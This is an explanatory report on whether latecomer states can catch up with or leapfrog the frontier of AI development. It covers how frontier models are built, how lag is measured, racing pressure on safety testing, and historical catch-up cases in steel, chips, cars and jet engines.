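# Can latecomer states leapfrog into frontier AI, and would more entrants intensify the race?

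## What the frontier is and what it means to catch up or leapfrog

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can handle many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer, whereas older AI systems usually did one job each. As of December 2026, American companies make the best models, Chinese companies are some months behind, and no other country has a model at the frontier. A model that led in spring can be ordinary by autumn, so a developer has to keep improving to hold its place.

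A latecomer is a state whose developers start well behind the leaders. Governments in that position worry, with reason, about depending on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had announced wider access for institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the order, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as proof of how much other countries' access depends on American decisions.

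The first question is whether a latecomer's developers can build models that match or beat the best. The second is what would happen to safety if they did, or if the latecomer only downloaded models that others had built.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights get their first useful values in pretraining, when the developer splits trillions of words of text and code into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same errors less likely. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP.

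After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the score may be whether the software passes its tests. This training can also combine several models. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models, the developers trained separate specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned the result.

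According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, a growing share of recent improvement comes from work done after pretraining, though more computing power in pretraining still helps. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a flagship model, OpenAI credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends).

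Some evidence suggests that a latecomer would struggle to compete in the cheaper later stages of training if it skipped the expensive first stage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American coding-tool company, gave a small model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code and then applied reinforcement learning to each version. The extra pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a weak base limits what the later stages can add. Cursor got around this problem by starting from someone else's strong base.

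In the last stage, deployment, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards such as filters that block requests about weapons, and runs it for customers on chips in data centres. Deployment also takes a lot of computing power, because a model often does better when it generates long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined set of tests, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Both settings used the same weights. So a country that obtained a frontier model for free would still need many chips to get frontier results from it at scale.

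Building frontier AI takes chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. Developers need thousands of specialised chips and data centres with enough power to run them. They use some of that computing power, called experiment compute, for research runs that test which methods work, so a latecomer that budgets only for the final training run will underestimate what it needs. Researchers decide which experiments to try. Data was once mostly text from the internet, but it now includes tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning and, for some followers, the answers of a better model. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and it is among the cheaper ways to narrow a gap.

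Money can buy most of these things, but securing a power connection or building an experienced research team takes time whatever the budget. Developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Winter-Levy and colleagues add that the United States and China together hold a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment, which explains much of how countries rank in AI.

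### Who leads in December 2026

The frontier is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable and Astra also top the index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), but their order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) scored Astra at 19.3%, Fable at 16.4% and Google's best model at 10.9% on 206 hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. China comes next, with many developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba,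 DeepSeek and Z.ai. The strongest downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the leader on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Everyone else is further behind. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, American models led eight of its nine component tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the ninth. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, the threshold above which a California law treats a model as a frontier model. Training compute doesn't directly measure capability, so the threshold is a rough guide at best, but capability rankings also place both companies behind the frontier.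 Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" for any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but influences how others deploy the models. More commonly, "middle power" means an advanced or influential state other than the United States and China.

Nearly all such comparisons cover only released models. Developers test models internally before release and may never release some, so the frontier including unreleased models is further ahead, by an amount outsiders cannot measure well. Raschka gives this caution about his own figures.

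### Open-weight and closed models

A closed or proprietary model stays on its developer's servers. Customers use it through an app or a programming interface (an API), and the developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the same distinction. Most leading American models are closed, and most strong open-weight models are Chinese.

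A latecomer that downloads open weights gets a finished model it can adapt, but learns only part of how to make the next one. *K2-Horizon* points out that developers of capable open-weight models rarely release the training data, the intermediate versions or the decisions behind them, and it calls its own models "fully open" because they come with all of these.

For a government that fears another June 2026, one advantage of downloaded weights is that no foreign authority can switch them off. For the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

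### Four things that people call catching up

News reports and ministers' speeches tend to run several different outcomes together, and they have quite different consequences.

Leapfrogging means overtaking the leader, usually by being first to adopt a new method or a new generation of the technology. It tends to need a window of opportunity, a period when the cost of entry falls or the leader's experience loses its value. No latecomer state has done this at the frontier of general-purpose AI. The nearest case is in the narrower field of open-weight models. In mid-2024 an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was a flagship of that field. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure. However, the Chinese developers overtook only the American companies that chose to publish their strongest weights. The leaders,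 Anthropic and OpenAI, sell their best models without releasing the weights, and they stayed ahead.

Catching up means narrowing the gap with the leader or closing it. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The index described the gap between the two countries as "effectively closed". In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead.

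Such verdicts depend heavily on the test, so a claim that a developer has caught up means little unless it specifies which test was used. On October 23, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, so that for the first time most of the index rested on questions or answers that developers could not see in advance. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi scored 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. The data analysis *How far behind are open models?* also found open models further behind on private tests than on public ones. Part of the reason may be that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. But the revised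 index also contained harder scientific work, and the American models may be better at it.

A fast follower, by contrast, repeatedly matches the leader's earlier level after a short delay but never passes the leader. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Moonshot's Kimi series is a fair example so far, because each new version has been a few months behind the leader.

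People measure this distance in time, in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If the follower has in December what the leader had in September, its backward-looking lag is three months. But if the leader made its autumn gains with computing power that the follower cannot get, the follower could need six months or a year to match them. The backward-looking lag is calculated from test scores and release dates. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, but it is more important for a government deciding whether to enter. When progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even if the lag in months stays the same.

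A country or company can adopt other people's models well without racing for the frontier. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, giving it further pretraining on a large body of mostly code, and then applying reinforcement learning. This produced a specialised coding model without the expense of building a general one from scratch. Cursor is a firm in the leading country, so adoption is not a sign of backwardness. It is also common. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

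How much a state gives up by adopting AI rather than building it depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a state that spreads good-enough models through its hospitals, factories and ministries may gain more than one that spends the same money on a sovereign model, which it builds or sponsors to avoid depending on foreign developers. If the premium is large, adopters need access to the best closed models, which they can lose. Usage rates are a poor measure of a country's capacity to build frontier models. Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries over half the population uses AI, and hardly any of those countries could train a frontier model.

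### Racing pressure

Two imaginary developers illustrate the worry about safety. Alder has a new model ready and wants four months to test whether it can help a novice make a weapon and whether it deceives the people who supervise it. Its only rival, Birch, is a year behind. Alder would lose some revenue by waiting but keep its lead, so it runs the tests.

Now suppose that Birch gets to within two months of Alder. If Alder tests for four months, Birch will release first and may win the customers, the investors and perhaps the government contracts, so Alder cuts its testing to one month. Birch's managers reason the same way and cut theirs. Each company would have preferred that both test for the full four months, but neither can see what the other is doing, and neither wants to be the only one that waited. Neither company is reckless, and Alder will cut its testing even if it only suspects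 that Birch is doing the same.

Racing pressure is the incentive to spend less time or effort on safety because a rival might get ahead. It grows with the prize for being first, and shrinks when an accident would hurt the company that caused it or when rivals can verify each other's precautions. It is narrower than competitive pressure in general. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that Chinese advances had intensified the pressure on American rivals. A company can respond to such pressure without compromising safety, for example by lowering prices or hiring more researchers. It becomes racing pressure when the company responds by shortening tests or weakening safeguards.

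If a third developer, Cedar, trains its own models and catches up, Alder has two rivals to watch instead of one, and any agreement to slow down must include Cedar too. If Cedar stays two years behind, Alder may ignore it. If Cedar never trains a frontier model but downloads Birch's weights and removes the safeguards, it adds a source of danger without competing for the lead. This might still affect Alder, because customers who can run a free model nearly as good as Alder's have less reason to pay, and Alder's best response may be to release its next model sooner.

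## When latecomers have overtaken leaders, and why

A newcomer such as Cedar changes the race for the lead only if it gets close to the front. Some latecomers in steel, electronics and cars got close to the leaders or overtook them, while others spent decades and billions of dollars without getting near. Much of the economic theory explains how a follower narrows the gap, but overtaking needs a further explanation, because a country that only copies the leader can at best draw level.

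### Why being behind can help

The classic argument comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Karl Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because a country that industrialises late may do so at a different speed and in a different way. It can import machines and methods that took the leader generations to work out, and start with large modern plants. But it usually lacks private savings and experienced businesspeople, so other institutions have to take their place. In nineteenth-century Germany, large banks financed heavy industry and helped to direct it. In Russia, which was poorer still, the state did this with tax money.

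The economist Moses Abramovitz explained the speed of catch-up by the age of the technology being replaced. A leader that replaces a ten-year-old machine, which was the best available when new, gains ten years of technical progress. A follower whose ten-year-old machine was already twenty years out of date when installed gains thirty. The further behind a country is, the more it gains from each replacement. As it catches up, the gains shrink, so the process slows down by itself. Abramovitz notes in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that this simple account doesn't predict any change of leader.

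It also can't explain why so many poor countries stayed poor. Abramovitz's answer was that they lacked "social capability", meaning technical education, experience in running large organisations, and banks and markets that can raise large sums. The countries with the best prospects are behind in technology but advanced in these other respects. He conceded that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it. This is a serious weakness, because one can always say afterwards that a country that failed to catch up lacked the capability.

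His evidence was labour productivity in sixteen countries from 1870 to 1979. The lower a country started, the faster it grew, almost without exception. The rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect reversal of the order. But as Abramovitz pointed out, all sixteen had industrialised successfully by the end, so the sample leaves out the countries that never caught up. The followers also drew closer to one another, but on average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century.

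He attributes the American lead partly to the technology of the period, which rewarded size. Mass production suited a country with a huge domestic market, plenty of capital and cheap raw materials. Smaller countries could understand the methods but couldn't use them as effectively. The American lead shrank quickly only after the Second World War, when large technological gaps coincided with better-educated workforces, open markets and heavy investment.

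### Getting in while a technology is young

Gerschenkron's latecomers mostly bought mature technology. In 1988 the economists Carlota Pérez and Luc Soete argued that a country can't overtake anyone that way, and that the time to enter is early in a technology's life. In *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (2001), Pérez restates the argument by dividing that life into four phases and asking what a newcomer needs in each.

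Entering an industry in its opening phase takes a lot of scientific knowledge, but much of that is available from universities. It takes little experience, because nobody has much yet, and old experience can even get in the way. Investment costs are fairly low, since no one has built specialised mass-production plants. During the two middle phases, the established firms build up patents, suppliers and practical know-how, and newcomers find it very hard to get in. In the last phase, entry becomes easier again in one respect, because the process is so standardised that a firm can buy the machinery and hire unskilled workers to run it. By then, though, the plant is expensive, the market has stopped growing and little profit is left.

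Latecomers therefore have two chances to enter an industry, when its technology is new and when it is mature, but only early entry is likely to put them in the lead. Pérez still sees a use for mature industries, because a country can learn in them and build up the roads, schools and suppliers it will need for the next technology.

But when entry is cheap, it is cheap for everyone, including new companies in the leading country. Pérez's own example of an open early phase is Silicon Valley and its thousands of imitators around the world, and Silicon Valley is in the United States, which was already the leader. A new technology may therefore displace the leading companies without displacing the leading country.

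Korean industry has supplied much of the detailed evidence on how latecomers enter. Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, compared several Korean industries and distinguished three routes:

- Path-following means taking up an older generation of the technology, which is cheap and easy to obtain. Korean makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools did this. A follower of this kind can't match the leaders' productivity and has to sell at the cheap end of the market.
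- Stage-skipping means passing over the older generations and adopting the one the leaders use now. Korean memory chips and cars belong here. If the newcomer also pays lower wages it can become a dangerous rival, which gives the leaders a reason not to sell it the technology.
- Path-creating means adopting a new generation before the leaders do. Korea did this with mobile phones, when it chose a radio standard called CDMA while the American and European markets ran on other systems.

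Keun Lee, one of the two economists, later summed up the limits of imitation as a "catch-up paradox": a country that only imitates the leader will not overtake it. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, also warns that trying something else is dangerous. The latecomer may back the wrong technology, or pick the right one but find no buyers while the product is still expensive and unreliable. Lee therefore advises weak firms not to attempt leapfrogging until they have built some research ability of their own.

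His account of Korean television shows one way to handle the first danger. In 1989 the government brought seventeen companies, laboratories and universities together to develop high-definition sets. Japanese firms led the field with an analogue system, and the Koreans at first followed their approach. In 1990 an American company demonstrated that digital television was possible, and the Korean group switched to digital. It didn't know which digital standard the United States would adopt, so it had different companies develop rival standards at the same time. LG also bought a 15% stake in Zenith, an American company with important digital patents, and later bought the rest. When the Americans settled on a standard, Korean firms were the first to make sets that met it. They hadn't invented digital television, but they had paid to prepare for several outcomes and had much less invested in analogue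 equipment than the Japanese.

### How a lead can become a handicap

A latecomer can adopt a better technology before the leader does, even though the leader has more money, better engineers and access to the same journals. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an explanation that doesn't require the leader to be lazy or short-sighted.

Their model has two countries with equal numbers of workers, and two goods, food and manufactures. Farm workers are equally productive everywhere. In manufacturing, productivity rises with experience, quickly at first and then more slowly. The experience stays in the country where workers gained it, on the assumption that much practical knowledge is hard to write down and passes from person to person.

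One country starts with more experience and makes all the manufactured goods, while the other grows food. As long as the technology stays the same, the leader keeps learning and the follower doesn't, so the lead grows. The leader's workers also earn more. If the world spends two thirds of its income on manufactured goods and one third on food, the leader's workers share twice as much money as the follower's, so each of them earns twice as much.

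For example, a worker in the leading country might produce 10 units a day with the old method and earn the equivalent of 10 units, while a worker in the follower country earns the equivalent of 5. A new method then arrives that yields 6 units a day per worker for beginners and 15 once a country has learned to use it well.

A factory owner in the leading country who switches to the new method loses 4 a day on each worker, who produces 6 units but costs 10. In the follower country, a worker using the new method also produces 6 but costs only 5, for a profit of 1. So only the follower switches. As its workers gain experience, their output rises from 6 to 10 and eventually to 15. The follower overtakes the leader, whose output stays at about 10 because its workers have already learned nearly everything they can about the old method.

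Owners in the leading country may know that the new method will reach 15, but they still have no reason to adopt it first, because in the model everyone in the country benefits from what one factory learns. An owner who bore the early losses would be training competitors without compensation. The country loses its lead because each firm sensibly decides to wait.

The paper lists four conditions for this result. The wage gap must be large, the new method must look worse at first to experienced producers, experience with the old method must not help much with the new one, and the new method must eventually be much better than the old one. Changing one number at a time shows how each condition affects the result.

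| Change to the example | Who adopts the new method | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | The follower only | The follower overtakes |
| The follower's workers already earn 8 | Nobody | The leader stays ahead |
| The new method yields 12 even for beginners | Both | The old lead disappears, but neither country has an advantage |
| Old experience helps, so the leader starts at 11 | Both | The leader stays ahead |
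| The new method never gets beyond 9 | The follower only | The gap narrows, but the leader stays ahead |

The result is therefore fragile. It also depends on firms keeping none of the benefit of what they learn, whereas patent-race theory usually assumes that firms own what they discover. A very large company that expects to keep most of its know-how might accept years of losses to reach 15. A government might too, and Brezis and colleagues say that a well-informed one could gain by paying its firms to switch.

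The paper's historical evidence is suggestive but thin. In 1700 income per head was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain. The Dutch were doing well from shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in cotton spinning, which the poorer English took up. By 1820 Britain was ahead. The paper also suggested that Japan might be about to overtake the United States, a common view at the time, but this didn't happen.

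### Weapons, organisations and wide adoption

In military history too, the state that invents a weapon is often not the one that gains most from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains this by adoption capacity, meaning a state's ability to supply the money and organisational change that an innovation demands. Rich established powers will usually adopt an innovation that mainly needs money, and so keep their position. But an old and successful armed force may be the last to adopt one that requires it to change how it recruits, trains and promotes people.

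Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Navy kept treating carriers mainly as support for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to develop massed air attack from the sea, and by the early 1940s they were ahead. Careers and habits can therefore tie a leader to an old method even where wages play no part, so the argument of Brezis and colleagues applies more widely than their model.

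In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that catching up is not easy for latecomers. They compare two attempts to copy a leading weapon. The first is Germany's attempt to match HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that entered service in 1906 and made earlier battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first ships of the same type in 1909, because its existing industries could supply the steel, guns and engines, and a good engineer could understand most of what went into the ship.

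The other case is the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China had foreign technology to study, a large budget and, according to American officials, stolen design data. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior. They attribute this to the complexity of a modern fighter, which has an enormous number of parts that affect one another. The solutions to many small problems exist only in the experience of the teams that found them. A stolen drawing shows what a part looks like, but often not how to make it or why an earlier version failed.

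This argument is strong on how quickly followers catch up but weaker on whether they eventually do. Twelve years is a long delay in an arms race, but China did get a stealth fighter and has since built it in large numbers. Much depends on whether the leader's next generation of technology arrives before the follower has mastered the present one.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, questions whether inventing the best version is what counts. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over a long period and find uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that they change the balance of power over decades, and that the country that adopts them most widely gains most. Wide adoption depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led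 the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, used machine tools in far more industries and became the leading economy.

Ding's account also helps to explain why the forecasts about Japan went wrong. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States had a much broader supply of people trained in software and computing and used computers across more of its economy. Ding is answering a different question from Pérez or Gilli and Gilli, however, because a country may grow rich and powerful by using a technology well and still have to buy the best version elsewhere.

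### Three latecomers that succeeded

The Korean steel company POSCO is a common example of a latecomer proving experts wrong. When Korea asked the World Bank to help pay for a large integrated steelworks, the Bank replied that the project was premature and made no economic sense. *Iron and steel helped Korea's industrial takeoff* (Ahn, 2010) lists good reasons for doubt: Korea had almost no iron ore, little capital, few skilled steelworkers and a small home market, and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient steelmakers.

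Those Japanese steelmakers made the project possible. *The Steel and Shipbuilding Industries of South Korea* (Shin and Ciccantell, 2009) reports that Nippon Steel's executives agreed in 1969 to provide technical and financial help, with around $140 million for construction. Some of the Japanese money was compensation for colonial rule. The Asia Business Daily reports that $119.48 million came from the fund Japan had set up to settle Korean claims. Japanese engineers helped with the plant while Korean workers trained in Japan. Construction began in 1970, and the first iron flowed on June 9, 1973. The Korea Times (2011) reports that the works reached full production in four months, eight months sooner than expected.

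POSCO's steel plant opened in 1973 with a capacity of about 1 million tons a year, which grew to 9.1 million by 1983. By 1985 its production costs were below Nippon Steel's, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that uses POSCO to argue that middle powers should consider building their own AI models. In 1986 US Steel partnered with POSCO to modernise a plant in California. POSCO passed Nippon Steel in output in 1998.

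POSCO fits Gerschenkron and stage-skipping well. It used much the same methods as its teacher, with newer equipment and lower wages, and the state gave it cheap loans and discounts on electricity and rail transport. Lee and Ki's *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry* (2017) adds that it expanded during slumps, when equipment was cheap. A latecomer can therefore overtake the leader without a new technology if the old one is mature and for sale, and if wages strongly affect production costs. Japan's own rise in steel is closer to the theory of Brezis and colleagues. Japanese mills moved quickly to the basic oxygen furnace, a faster way of turning iron into steel, while American companies had invested heavily in older furnaces. Lee and Ki date Japan's overtaking of the United States to 1980.

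POSCO also depended on a seller that didn't see it as a threat. Shin and Ciccantell explain that Japanese steelmakers had too much capacity and that there was political pressure to move polluting industries abroad. A latecomer can't count on finding such a seller, and finding one doesn't guarantee success. Nigeria began building the Ajaokuta steelworks with Soviet technology around 1980 and spent billions of dollars on it, but four decades later its blast furnace had never operated. Ajaokuta's failure weakens the case for citing POSCO as proof that bold state projects pay off.

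Samsung entered a much faster-changing market in memory chips. Its founder decided in 1983 to make DRAM, the working memory of computers, and was ready to spend at least $100 million, according to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022). Samsung skipped the earliest products and started with the 64-kilobit chip, using a design licensed from Micron, a small American company short of cash. It also hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States and paid Japanese engineers for advice. It was several years behind the leaders and lost heavily when prices collapsed in the mid-1980s.

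Samsung kept building factories through the slump. It was also lucky that in 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised the price of Japanese chips. A new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years and needed new equipment, so newcomers had frequent chances to catch up. For the four-megabit generation, chipmakers had to choose whether to cut the capacitors, which store charge, down into the silicon or stack them on top. Toshiba, then a leader, cut them into the silicon, while Samsung stacked them, which turned out to be easier to manufacture in volume. In 1992, nine years after entering the market, Samsung developed a 64-megabit chip ahead of its rivals and became the world's largest DRAM maker.

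Experience did carry over from one generation of DRAM to the next, so the theory of Brezis and colleagues explains only part of Samsung's rise. Samsung's willingness to keep losing money mattered at least as much. It could afford the losses because it belonged to a large industrial group that made profits elsewhere and had government support.

Chinese electric vehicles are the clearest case of a latecomer using a change of technology to overtake the leaders. From the 1980s China let foreign carmakers in through joint ventures, hoping that their Chinese partners would learn to make good petrol cars. After more than twenty years the foreign companies still had better engines and gearboxes. Electric cars need batteries instead, which Chinese companies such as BYD already made for mobile phones.

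In 2009 the Chinese government started large subsidies for buyers and makers of electric vehicles. It later favoured cars with domestic batteries, which kept Korean suppliers out while Chinese ones grew. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated total support from 2009 to 2023 at about $230 billion. In 2024 nearly half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids, and China accounted for almost two thirds of worldwide sales of these cars. In 2025 BYD passed the American company Tesla in annual sales of fully electric cars.

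Nearly every condition in the theories held here. Experience with engines lost much of its value, established carmakers had factories and suppliers to protect, and electric cars were at first expensive and inconvenient. The state dealt with Lee's second danger by creating a market. But entry was expensive, contrary to what Pérez's account of early phases might suggest, and Tesla used the same opening even though it came from a country with a large car industry.

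### Two attempts that went badly

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project shows the risk of choosing the wrong path. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to overtake American computing within ten years. Japanese companies had done well by making machines compatible with IBM's, but the ministry wanted something original. Its researchers designed computers that used many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts. They expected these machines to understand language and give expert advice.

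The project ended in 1992 after the government had spent more than $400 million. It produced working machines and trained many researchers, but Japanese computer companies had little use for the technology, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Ordinary processors had meanwhile improved so fast that cheap general-purpose computers could do much of what the special machines were built to do. In terms of the worked example, Japan had adopted a method that never got beyond 9. It had tried to create a new path, as the theory recommends, but had committed to a single approach, whereas the television consortium a few years later backed several.

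With jet engines, China had the opposite problem. It was clear which technology to aim for, but China couldn't master it quickly. Work on the WS-10, an engine for fighter aircraft, began in the 1980s. The government approved the design in 2005, but years of reliability problems followed, and the air force kept buying Russian engines, which powered early production models of the J-20 fighter. In 2016 China merged its engine makers into one state company with 50 billion yuan in capital, then about $7.5 billion. When the country's new airliner, the C919, entered commercial service in 2023, it used engines from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran.

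The difficulty is in the hottest part of the engine. Turbine blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, run cooling channels through it and coat it with ceramic. An engineer can cut a blade open and measure all this, but still not learn how to cast thousands with almost no defects. Durability is also slow to test, since some faults appear only after thousands of hours of flying.

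This closely matches what Gilli and Gilli say about complex weapons. No technological break has made old experience worthless either, because each generation of engine builds on the one before. China has still made progress, and by the early 2020s new J-20s were flying with versions of the WS-10. "Failure" here means that after more than thirty years of effort, China has become less dependent but has not taken the lead.

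### Five questions to ask about a technology

The theories and cases suggest five questions about whether latecomers can catch up in a particular technology. The questions leave out social capability and patience, which are features of the country rather than the technology.

1. Is the knowledge codified? Knowledge is codified when people have written it down or built it into equipment that others can buy. The test is whether a competent team with the documents and the machines could get the same results, or would also need people who had done the work before.

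2. How high is the entry cost? The sum should include the years of losses before the product sells, as well as the first factory. A high cost rules out small firms and poor states, but Samsung and the Chinese government show that a determined backer can pay it. It is a more serious obstacle when it rises with every generation, because the latecomer then has to find more money each time just to keep its place.

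3. Does experience transfer to the next generation? If it does, the leader begins each new round ahead. This can differ between parts of the same product: a carmaker's knowledge of engines is of little use in an electric car, but its knowledge of brakes, bodies and safety still is.

4. Is the leader tied to an old method? Factories, high wages, profitable products and established careers can all make a switch unattractive. It isn't enough that the leading companies are slow. If a start-up in the same country can take up the new method, the latecomer has to beat the start-up as well.

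5. Can the follower buy the key inputs? These may be machines, materials, licences or expert help. Sellers' attitudes can change once the buyer becomes a rival, or once their governments take an interest, so a latecomer also needs to know how long it could carry on if the supply stopped.

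## How far behind the followers are

Anyone could see POSCO overtake Nippon Steel by comparing their output in tons, but AI has no such unit. Analysts instead test models on sets of questions and tasks, called benchmarks, combine the results into a score, and work out how long ago the leader had a model with the same score. Every step involves choices, and estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models anywhere from about five weeks to eight months behind.

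### How test results become a score

The simplest method is to average each model's test results. Artificial Analysis does this with its own choice of tests and weights. An average is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on that choice and doesn't work for comparing models evaluated on different tests.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, can compare models that have taken different tests. It assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every question, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

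probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this formula, which statisticians call a one-parameter model because it describes each question with a single number. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance of success, the 460-point difference would give GPT-5.5 odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

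For each benchmark, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also estimates a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar strength well.

### How a score becomes a number of months

An analyst calculates a backward-looking lag by finding when the leader reached the follower's score. But developers release models weeks or months apart, so the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On the ECI, scaling01 placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex, then 5.3 months old, and GPT-5.4 Pro, then 4.4 months old, so either number is a defensible lag. An analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gave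 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on when models happen to be released, but they can hide a real change of pace.

A lag also grows until the follower's next release. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the same model 93 days behind on December 3. Moonshot had been selling access to it since October 23, as Willison reported at the time, and using that date instead of November 4 would give a lag of 52 days.

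Estimating the forward-looking lag takes more guesswork. In July scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. Anthropic hadn't published a score on Epoch's scale, so scaling01 estimated one from Anthropic's own index and extended the Chinese trend line until it reached that score. This gave a date of March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The lag was roughly twice the backward-looking one because Anthropic had just made a large jump.

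So far Moonshot seems to be ahead of that forecast. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview was only slightly stronger than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview. However, Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, and Chinese models tend to do better on that company's indices than on the ECI.

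### The estimates

The longest series of data on the gap comes from Epoch AI. Between 2023 and December 2025, every model that led on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was American. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

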